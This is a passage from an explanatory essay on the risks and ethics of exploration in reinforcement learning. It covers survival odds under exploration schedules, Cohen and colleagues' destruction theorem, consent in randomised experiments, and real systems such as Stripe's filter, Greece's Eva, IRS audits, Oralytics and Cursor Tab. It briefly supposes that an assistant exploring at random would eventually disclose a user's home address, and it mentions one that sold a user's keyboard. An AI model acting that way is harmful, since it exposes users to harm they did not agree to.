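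Both *Musings on Exploration* and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* would replace forced exploration with experiments that the agent chooses for their value. The agent would take an action that seems worse only when it expected the information to outweigh the loss. This avoids random actions with disastrous results, but it gives weaker guarantees of learning. An agent that starts out convinced that any departure from its routine is catastrophic will never run the experiment that could prove it wrong.

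## What a rare random action costs

When an agent can recover from its errors, the price of exploration is easy to calculate:

expected cost = expected number of random tries × average loss per try

At a fraud rate of 5 per cent, the roughly seven releases that a 0.5/t schedule makes in a million decisions cost the company about $15 on average. The actual result varies, with a 70 per cent chance that all seven orders are legitimate and the company gains $21, and a 26 per cent chance that exactly one is fraudulent and the company loses $82, which is too little to disrupt its business.

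The loss per try is a difference in action values, so it includes any effect of the try on later rewards. It also depends on how the agent will act later, including how often it will explore.

### When exploration changes which action is best

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has three states, two actions (l and r) and a discount factor of 0.9. For an agent that never explores, r is the better action in state y, where it is worth 75.8 and l is worth 74.9. But r can lead to state z, where taking r again is a serious mistake. An agent will make that mistake often if half of its actions are exploratory. In state y, r is then worth 58.6 and l is worth 58.8, so l is better.

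A driver whose hands occasionally jerk the wheel should likewise avoid the cliff road, even if it is the shortest route for everyone else.

Q-learning ignores the agent's future exploration, so it favours r however much the agent explores. SARSA accounts for it and learns to favour l while exploration is heavy. If exploration then fades, r becomes the better action again at some exploration rate between one half and zero.

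Choosing l recovers only 0.2 of the value lost to exploration. The best available value still falls by 17, from 75.8 to 58.8. Singh and colleagues note that the choice of action can matter much more in other environments. But SARSA learns which states are dangerous by making damaging mistakes in them, which works only if the agent can tolerate repeating them.

### Surviving a million decisions

An *irreversible error* is a mistake after which no later action can restore the former prospects. Suppose that each try of some untaken action has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends the agent's operation for good. With a probability of 0.5/t of trying the action at decision t, the chance of surviving T decisions is

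(1 − 0.005/1) × (1 − 0.005/2) × … × (1 − 0.005/T) ≈ exp(−0.005 × (ln T + 0.577))

For a million decisions, the chance is about 93 per cent. It then falls very slowly, reaching one half after roughly 10⁶⁰ decisions, but still tends to zero.

If the exploration probabilities have an infinite sum, the agent tries the action infinitely often, which guarantees that it learns the action's value. But if each try carries the same risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If the probabilities have a finite sum, the agent has some chance of surviving forever, but it will at some point stop trying the action, perhaps before learning its value.

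| Probability of trying the action at decision t | Expected tries in a million decisions if nothing goes wrong | Chance of surviving a million decisions | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/t² | 0.8 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.5/t | 7.2 | 93% | 0 |
| 0.001 throughout | 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 × 0.9999ᵗ | 5,000 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | about 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.5/t^(1/3) | 7,500 | about 3 × 10⁻³³ | 0 |

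Under exponential decay, the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent has some chance of surviving forever, but that chance is very small when it makes 5,000 exploratory tries early on. The 0.5/t schedule is fairly safe over a million decisions only because it hardly explores. The schedules that gave usefully accurate estimates in that time almost certainly end in catastrophe.

The agent cannot first use random tries to check that the action is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 per cent, it needs 299 tries without a catastrophe. An agent facing a risk of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many. The chance is the same for any other risk limit, because 95 per cent confidence requires enough tries that an agent at the limit would survive them only 5 per cent of the time.

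An agent could survive infinitely many tries if each one were safer than the last. If the risk on the nth try is 0.01/n², the chance of surviving all of them is about 98 per cent. An operator might approximate this by restricting the agent more on each try, for example by lowering its spending limit. But the later tries then measure the value of the restricted action, not the original one.

### A thousand situations, each with its own counter

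The 93 per cent figure is for one action in one situation, but the standard c/n(s) schedule keeps a separate counter for every situation.

Suppose there are 1,000 situations, each with one dangerous action that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each time it is tried, and the agent visits each situation a million times. It then makes 7.2 dangerous tries per situation on average, or 7,200 in total. If operation continues after each catastrophe, for example because the company replaces the agent and keeps its counters, the expected number of catastrophes is 72. If the first catastrophe ends operation permanently, the chance that the agent completes all its visits without one is about 5 × 10⁻³².

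These figures are for a billion decisions. If the agent makes only a million, spread evenly over the 1,000 situations, it visits each situation 1,000 times and still makes 3.7 dangerous tries in each, for 37 expected catastrophes overall. Cutting the number of decisions by a factor of a thousand only halves the harm, because most of the exploration happens while each counter is still low.

With a single counter for all 1,000 situations, the agent would make only about 11 dangerous tries in a billion decisions, with 0.1 expected catastrophes. But it would then make no tries in most situations, so it would have to assume that what it learned in one situation holds in the others.

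An assistant that writes emails almost never meets the same situation twice, so if it counted visits to each situation separately, every count would stay at one and it would explore at the initial rate forever. It therefore has to judge which situations are similar enough to share a counter, and misjudging this can also be dangerous.

Common measures of performance can hide these losses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that learning theory usually requires only that an agent's average regret per decision tend to zero. Suppose an agent takes a 1 per cent risk in 1,000 of its million decisions. Its average risk per decision is only one in 100,000, but its chance of surviving all million is 0.004 per cent. If the number of risky decisions grows as the square root of the total, both the average risk and the chance of survival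 tend to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore judge the agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision.

Discounting can also hide the losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, all future rewards are worth at most 10. A 1 per cent risk of destruction then lowers the agent's expected value by at most 0.1, so the agent would accept that risk for an immediate gain of 0.2, though its owner might strongly disagree. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that when rewards are bounded, the expected regret from any one action is bounded too, which allows ordinary algorithms to ignore risk and try everything. The paper drops the bound and proves two impossibility results, on why caution is necessary and on how much it can achieve.

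### The destruction theorem

The examples so far involve random draws on a fixed schedule. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers agents that explore deliberately. Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. What happens next can depend on the whole history, and the environment never resets. They scale the value of a policy so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

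The theorem has two premises:

- *Asymptotic optimality*: in every environment that a computer program can describe, the agent's value approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1.
- *No Heaven*: in the true environment, the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may receive perfect rewards now and then, but not almost all the time from some point on.

The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The event of interest is the agent's destruction.

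An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring forever, and the agent could cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε by carrying out a plan of fixed length from that situation. For example, a warehouse robot may keep passing an open lift shaft that it could fall into by turning left and driving forward for three seconds.

The main step of the proof is to show that the agent must try every such plan infinitely often, including harmful ones:

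1. Suppose the robot drives towards the shaft five times and then never again.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which all rewards are perfect forever. A program can describe this environment, so the robot has to become optimal there too.
3. The robot never makes a sixth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. By the No Heaven premise, its value doesn't approach 1 in either.
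4. In the imagined environment, the robot could get a value of 1 whenever it passes the shaft, by making the sixth attempt. It keeps missing this opportunity, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop making them. (Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans with several steps, one step at a time.) If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

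Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for agents that become optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible at a regular rate.

#### Does an agent need to be asymptotically optimal?

The first premise is very demanding because the agent must take seriously the possibility that an action that has failed five times will bring perfect rewards forever from the sixth try onward. The proof would not apply to an agent that could rule out such environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues chose this broad class of environments because the real world is not a small set of states that an agent can fully observe. They apply their result to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment beforehand.

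A less demanding standard can also require an agent to keep exploring. The Lai–Robbins bound, for example, implies that an agent whose regret grows slowly can never permanently stop taking inferior actions. If some of those actions carried a fixed risk of destruction, the agent would eventually be destroyed, even though it never considered a possibility as strange as perfect rewards on the sixth try.

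An agent can instead give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show this with a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments and maximises its expected reward. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming. The discount factor is 0.9.

At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the uncertain action already pays. Trying it once and then returning to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

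(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the date does come later, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever. The agent weighs that possibility before it stops trying, whereas the greedy payment filter gets stuck without weighing it. Cohen and colleagues consider the agent's behavior reasonable, especially when exploration is dangerous. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though he worried that he might be missing something wonderful.

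An agent that declines to explore can miss out on a lot of reward when the danger is unlikely. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes experiments with bandits that may contain traps. When only one world in a hundred was risky, the agent that plans for the worst case had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

#### Is there no heaven?

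The second premise is much easier to satisfy. If we rescale the payment filter's rewards so that −$100 becomes 0 and $3 becomes 1, allowing orders with a 1 per cent fraud rate has a value of 0.99. The filter can't predict the remaining frauds, so its value never approaches 1. The same is true of almost any task with lasting, unavoidable losses.

An operator could break the premise by giving the agent perfect rewards forever. An agent that recognised this could safely stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They add that even without the premise, the conclusion holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. One of these agents uses a form of Thompson sampling, and two others explore when they expect to gain enough information. All three explore less and less as they learn, but the conclusion still applies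 to them because they never stop.

#### What "incapacitated" means

If the agent is not destroyed, it must become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated* because an agent with broad abilities in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could reach that state only by losing most of its ordinary abilities. Psychiatric hospitals, for example, restrict access to pens because patients could use them to harm themselves.

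The word "incapacitated" fits narrower agents less well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. The payment filter can only allow or block orders, and if neither action can damage the computer it runs on, its own destruction was never accessible. A fence around the lift shaft would make the fall inaccessible without making the robot worse at its job. Under the formal definition, an event is also inaccessible if opportunities for it keep arising but the chance of success shrinks towards zero, as when each try is safer than the last.

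The theorem applies to any event, not only to the agent's destruction. For an assistant like the one that sold Matt Robb's keyboard, the event could be giving the user's home address to a stranger. An asymptotically optimal assistant will eventually do this unless it loses the ability. So designers who want both asymptotic optimality and a guarantee that an event never happens have to make the event impossible, because the agent will not learn to avoid it permanently.

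The theorem does not specify when harm will occur, so whether a particular system is in danger during its working life depends on how often it explores, how many situations it meets and how risky each exploratory action is.

### Heaven or Hell

Asymptotic optimality also has a weakness as a standard of success: it compares the agent's performance only with the best it can still achieve. After the robot has fallen down the shaft, nothing it does makes any difference, so its policy counts as optimal. The infinite exploration condition has the same weakness, since it covers only the situations an agent keeps returning to.

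In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use their "Heaven or Hell" problem to show what happens under a stricter standard. An agent has two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it cannot tell which is which. Trying either action risks permanently low rewards, but avoiding it could mean missing permanently high ones.

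Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. If the agent picks the first action with probability q, it loses an average of (1 − q)T over T steps when that action leads to Heaven, and qT when it leads to Hell. For any q, the larger of these losses is at least T/2. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent that chooses wrongly at first loses reward on only one step and can use what it learned on later steps. Here the agent also learns which action was right, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

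Adding a third action that keeps the agent where it is, at a reward of 0.5 per step, would let it avoid Hell. But by staying there it would earn 0.5 less per step than in Heaven, so its guaranteed regret would still be T/2 and the learning problem would remain unsolved.

Plaut and colleagues group approaches to the problem by their assumptions. Most research assumes that every error is recoverable, either because the agent restarts periodically, because every state can be reached from every other, or because past errors don't count toward the standard of success, as in asymptotic optimality. Other research gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. The remaining approach is outside help, and both Cohen and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues propose agents that can ask a mentor.

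The problem is an extreme case because the agent knows nothing about its two actions. A real assistant has plenty of evidence that disclosing a home address is more dangerous than asking the user first, which it can use without trying both. Random exploration ignores this evidence when it selects an action.

### People who did not choose the experiment

The harm from a random action often falls on someone other than the agent's owner. If the filter releases a fraudulent order, the cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it. If a lender refuses a good applicant at random, the applicant may lose a house. Even a small average loss may be unacceptable to the people who bear it, particularly if they did not agree to it.

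#### Consent

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms do not ask for users' consent, and rarely tell them, when they run *A/B tests*, which randomly give people one of two versions of something. The risk is usually minimal because most tests compare messages or formats, but the paper advises more care with sensitive topics. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes a well-known Facebook experiment on whether emotions spread between people. For a week, researchers showed 700,000 randomly assigned users slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language or no change.

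If the company randomises only the people who consent, the estimate describes only those volunteers, because everyone else still has zero probability of receiving the untaken action. Asking for consent is also a problem in fraud detection, since telling fraudsters about random releases would encourage them to attempt fraud.

It can also be unclear whose consent matters. The user of an assistant may agree to let it try different ways of negotiating, but the people who receive its emails have not agreed to this.

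#### Equal treatment

A random draw treats people with identical cases differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses experiments that give money to some poor households and not to others. If two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify paying only one of them. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the groups that received nothing saw the division as unfair. The paper also cites emerging evidence that random selection can cause resentment, lower well-being and even conflict.

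A lottery is easier to defend when there isn't enough money for everyone, because any other method of selection would also leave somebody out. This defence doesn't apply to the payment filter, which could allow or block every order of a given kind. The company has to justify the unequal treatment by the value of the information, most of which goes to the company and its future customers.

#### Do people object to the experiment itself?

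*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing the checklist on doctors' badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting it on posters got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other, to find out which works better, got 2.74.

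Lack of consent was a common complaint about the experiments. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues coded the comments, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment mentioned missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy applied to everyone did so, although nobody in the policy scenarios had given consent either.

The pattern was weaker but still present when patients at a walk-in clinic were already getting one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free. Healthcare professionals reacted much like the general public. But the studies found no clear difference for basic income policies.

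Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose one dessert contains dairy, which 30 per cent of people can't eat, and another contains peanuts, which a different 30 per cent can't eat. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent, but an experiment that hands out both at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody minds experiments. Meyer and colleagues' scenario about self-driving cars fits this explanation. Of their participants, 11.5 per cent objected to one policy, 19 per cent to the other, and 28 per cent to the experiment, slightly less than the first two figures combined.

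On this view, the right comparison is between the experiment and each person's less preferred policy. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the difference for seven of the nine scenarios and found almost none, with average ratings of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less preferred policy. They had to pair ratings from different people, because each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option. They also argued that the other two scenarios were flawed. In the hospital scenario, for example, only the description of the experiment reveals that the director could use both badges and posters but withholds one.

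Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about self-driving cars, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own less preferred policy. Across all five, 24 per cent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. The experiment was ranked worst by 44 per cent and best by 37 per cent.

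It is still unclear how general the effect is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports on a later project that found the aversion when it repeated an original study exactly, but no general aversion in studies that changed the wording and broadened the set-up. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered, and that some of the studies' measures did show aversion.

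People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) examines a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When the researchers asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39 per cent of respondents chose an experiment over using either of two policies for everyone. When they asked people what they would choose, 61 per cent picked the experiment. In a separate group whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent picked it, as did 67 per cent of 75 policymakers and practitioners who faced the same real choice.

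The participants had a reason to want the information, because some of them would later earn money for predicting the results correctly. They were also deciding for other people, and the stakes were low. Their choices show that many people are willing to assign others at random to learn something, but they don't show whether those others would agree.

All these studies compare options where neither is known to be better, whereas forced exploration takes an action that the system currently rates as worse. Meyer and colleagues note that many ethicists would reject a trial that gives some patients a treatment already known to be inferior. Random tries are therefore easiest to justify when the system's estimates are so uncertain that the greedy action may well not be the best one, and hardest to justify when the evidence already shows that the action being tried is harmful. A schedule that depends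 only on the number of past decisions treats both cases the same.

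## Systems in use that randomise on purpose

In a talk published in 2018, Manapat described how Stripe deliberately released some of the payments its filter would otherwise have blocked. Stripe first gave every such payment the same chance of release. It later released more of the payments that the filter was less certain about, which a schedule based only on the number of past decisions can't do. Most of Manapat's figures are illustrations, and Stripe may have changed its practice since.

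### Stripe's payment filter

Manapat explains the need for random releases with an example about retraining. A company trains a fraud model and blocks every payment that scores above 50 out of 100. A year later it trains a replacement in the same way, which does much worse. The main cause is that the first model blocked much of the fraud, so the second learned only from the frauds that got through, though fraudsters also change their methods. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, warns that a model trained in this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that the previous model blocked.

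Under the first rule, the filter released 5 per cent of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's example of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of those 900,000 are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. The filter releases 5,000 of these at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent.

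The filter's *precision*, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is therefore about 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Its *recall*, the share of all fraud that it flags, is

80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89

To train the next model, the company gives each released payment a weight of 20 and every other allowed payment a weight of 1.

If each fraud costs $100, as in the earlier examples, the 4,000 frauds released under the uniform rule cost $400,000 per million payments. Many of those releases also reveal little, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one that scores 51 could easily be honest.

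Stripe therefore made the release probability fall as the score rises. In Manapat's illustration, the probability is 0.3 at a score of 55, 0.2 at 65, and perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at 100, though the real curve was much flatter. Manapat suggests thinking of this as spending a budget, for example $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. At $100 per fraud, that budget covers 100 frauds, which allows 125 releases if 80 per cent of released payments are fraudulent, but 1,000 if only 10 per cent are.

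A short calculation indicates how steep the curve should be. Suppose the company wants to estimate the amount of fraud among its blocked payments and already has a good guess of the fraud rate f at each score. With augmented weighting, a payment released with probability e adds about f(1 − f)/e to the variance, and its expected cost is $100 × f × e. For a fixed budget, the total variance is smallest when

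e is proportional to √(1 − f)

The filter should then release payments with a 50 per cent chance of fraud about seven times as often as those with a 99 per cent chance. This supports a release rate that falls as the chance of fraud rises, but much less steeply than from 0.3 to 0.0001.

A steep curve also makes the estimates unstable. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and at first the figures fluctuated. A payment released with probability 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. In the example above, one such payment that proved honest would lower the estimated precision from 80 to 73 per cent until it left the window.

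The falling curve also relies on the scores being roughly right. If the filter wrongly gives a group of honest customers scores near 100, it will release very few of their payments, and the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

Stripe also had to decide what counts as one decision. A fraudster whose card is declined may retry it ten times in a row. If each attempt had its own 5 per cent chance of release, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one went through. The weighting also requires attempts to be independent, and these aren't. Manapat recommends making one draw for the whole checkout session, so that the filter allows or blocks all the session's payments together.

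### COVID-19 tests at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 of the country's entry points. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* that a greedy rule would have left Eva without recent data on many types of traveller within days, so an outbreak among them could have gone unnoticed.

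Eva grouped travellers into types, usually by country, with separate types for regions where recent results indicated a higher risk. Each type had an index that rose with its estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of the estimate. Eva gave each test to a traveller from the type with the highest index.

Results took up to two days, so without an adjustment, Eva would have kept choosing the same type. After assigning each test, it therefore entered the result it expected, for example 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimated infection rate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty. The type's index then changed to account for the pending result, and other types could rank highest.

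Eva randomly picked which passengers of each type to test, but not how many. Bastani and colleagues preferred this design to Thompson sampling partly because officials could follow the reasoning. It was easy to explain to officials that testing a seemingly low-risk group, which may look wasteful, made sense because the group's true infection rate might be much higher than the estimate.

Eva also kept exploration above a minimum. It ignored test results older than about two weeks and gave the rest a fraction of their full weight, typically between a tenth and a half. The team adjusted that fraction so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every two weeks, which they considered roughly enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

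Even 500 tests provide limited evidence about such low rates. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, there is an 8 per cent chance that all 500 are negative, and at 0.1 per cent there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one positive. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the average for countries under the same travel restrictions. Without this step, its estimates for 1 September would on average have been less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected.

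After an initial surge in August, about 40 per cent of tests went to travellers whom a greedy rule would not have tested. Eva used these tests to keep its estimates current. As a result, the estimated infection rate among travellers tested on a given day was, on average, about 20 per cent lower than under the greedy rule.

Bastani and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate how many infections other ways of choosing travellers would have found. During the peak season, testing travellers at random would have found 54 per cent as many as Eva, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Random testing would have needed about 85 per cent more tests to find the same number. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, random testing would have found 73 per cent as many as Eva. Choosing travellers by their countries' published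 cases, deaths or test positivity would have found between 69 and 80 per cent as many as Eva in the peak season.

These comparisons show the benefit of targeting tests with fresh data, but they don't measure the benefit of exploration separately. That would require knowing how a greedy version of Eva would have done over the whole season as its data on the travellers it wasn't testing went out of date. Published statistics were a poor substitute for testing, which is indirect evidence that exploration was useful. Models based only on cases, deaths and testing figures were barely better than chance at predicting which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5 per cent.

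Tested travellers had to isolate for one or two days while they waited for their results. Exploration also put people in Greece at risk, because they might meet an infected traveller whom a greedy rule would have caught. Eva's exploration also depended on laboratories. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta note in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that if all the tests for one type of traveller went to the same laboratory, a disruption there could leave Eva with no information about that type.

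### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates the two tasks that Eva combined. Its operational audits target returns that are likely to understate the tax owed. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. Officials group returns by income and tax credits claimed, then draw at random from each group.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap* and to train the model that helps select returns for operational audits. The tax gap is the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay, which the IRS put at $441 billion in a 2019 estimate. Operational audits can't simply replace the random ones, because they cover returns selected for looking suspicious.

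Random audits are less profitable than targeted ones and often burden people who did nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both collect money and measure the tax gap. They tested this in a simulation using research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It then estimated the average amount by which an audit would change a return.

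| How the algorithm chose and estimated | Tax recovered | Bias | Standard deviation of the error | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, estimate from a model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Partly random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Partly random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
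| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The greedy algorithm recovered the most tax, although its lead over the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. But its estimate of the average change was biased by 16 per cent. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced this bias to 6 per cent. An estimate based only on those random audits avoids the model's bias in principle, but it is very imprecise because there are so few.

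Henderson and colleagues propose *adaptive bin sampling*, which makes riskier returns more likely to be audited without excluding the others. It groups returns by predicted risk, picks a group with a probability that rises with its risk, and picks a return at random within that group. Inverse propensity weighting then gives an unbiased estimate. An optional minimum probability for each group keeps the weights from becoming too large, which is also why Stripe needed limits on its release probabilities.

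Combining bias and standard deviation into one typical error gives about 25 per cent for adaptive bin sampling, which is unbiased, and 10 per cent for the partly random algorithm with a model. Henderson and colleagues still favour the unbiased method because public agencies often have to provide statistically valid estimates. Random errors also tend to cancel out when an agency averages many years, whereas a bias in the same direction every year doesn't.

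Greedy selection may have done well partly because the pool of returns was a random sample that changed every year, and because errors in the model's predictions led it to select a variety of returns for audit. Henderson and colleagues caution that a greedy algorithm might explore too little in a larger population.

The simulation did not test any of these methods in live audits, although Henderson and colleagues say that the IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection. By 2022 the agency's real random sample had been shrinking, and there was pressure to cut it further. Estimates from a random sample of 15,000 should have a standard deviation of about 3 per cent, roughly a fifth of that in the table's first row. Halving the sample would raise this to about 4 per cent.

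Taxpayers who filed correctly bear much of the burden. If 53 per cent of the 15,000 random audits change the tax by less than $200, about 8,000 people a year go through a detailed examination for little or no correction.

### A toothbrushing trial with fixed limits

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. Electric toothbrushes with sensors recorded how well participants brushed.

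The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. The ordinary version would send a prompt with a probability equal to its current belief that the prompt would help, so that probability could get very close to 0 or 1. Oralytics instead passes the estimated benefit x through an S-shaped curve:

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c exp(−bx)]ᵏ

The constants b, c and k set the curve's shape. The algorithm averages ρ(x) over the plausible values of x to get the probability of a prompt, so this probability always stays between L_min and L_max. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that these limits give researchers enough data on both actions to answer scientific questions after the trial.

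Similar limits on action probabilities are common in digital health. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations for Oralytics. *reBandit* (2024), which describes an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, and *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) both set the limits at 0.2 and 0.8. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), on an app that suggests physical activity, says limits stop the algorithm from locking itself into one policy. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) also keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

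If the probability of sending a prompt were kept between 0.1 and 0.9, each participant would receive an average of at least 14 prompts in 140 decisions, even if the algorithm estimated that prompts were useless. If the probability were 0.5/t at decision t, the average would be fewer than three. The limits would also keep the weights in a later analysis to at most 10, compared with 10,000 for some of the payments in Manapat's example.

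Even 14 prompts give little information about one person. A participant's brushing score had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds between sessions, so an average over 14 sessions has a standard error of about 17 seconds. Over 72 participants, the same limits would give about 1,000 prompts and a standard error of 2 seconds, if sessions were independent. This helps explain why Trella and colleagues used one model for everyone, although it can miss differences between people. In simulations based on the trial, the average brushing score was slightly higher with the shared model (69.7 seconds) than with separate models (69.4 seconds).

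They then checked whether the algorithm had really learned when prompts helped. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect there, and compared the algorithm's estimates from the real trial with those from the simulations. The evidence suggested that prompts helped in the evening when a participant had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also suggested that prompts didn't help in the morning when a participant was brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, prompts had appeared to help, but the simulations without any effect often produced the same pattern, so what the algorithm appeared to have learned may have been chance, even though it had kept exploring.

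Random exploration helps later analysis only if the records match what happened. When the Oralytics software couldn't build a normal schedule, it sent prompts with a probability of 0.5, so the propensity was still known. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* describes a more awkward fault, in which some participants received blank schedules and so had no chance of a prompt, although the algorithm had assigned them a positive one. The team recorded the affected people and times so that later analyses could account for the fault. A separate error made seven participants' data unusable.

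Participants are worse off when exploration sends them a useless prompt or withholds a useful one. People can also learn to ignore prompts if they get too many, so the algorithm's reward includes a penalty for prompting someone who has recently received many.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, a language model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on users' responses. At the time, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

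In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, which makes outputs more likely if they received a high reward and less likely if they received a low one. The method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their responses. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

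Tab explores by sampling from its own ordinary output. Jackson and colleagues describe no forced exploration and no minimum probability for any action. This makes it hard for the model to recover after it wrongly learns to withhold a kind of suggestion. Suppose it shows that kind with probability q, and the average reward is r when it does. If training adjusts the log-odds of showing it, the average push towards showing it more is

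q(1 − q) r

At q = 0.001 this is about 250 times weaker than at q = 0.5, and at q = 0 it disappears.

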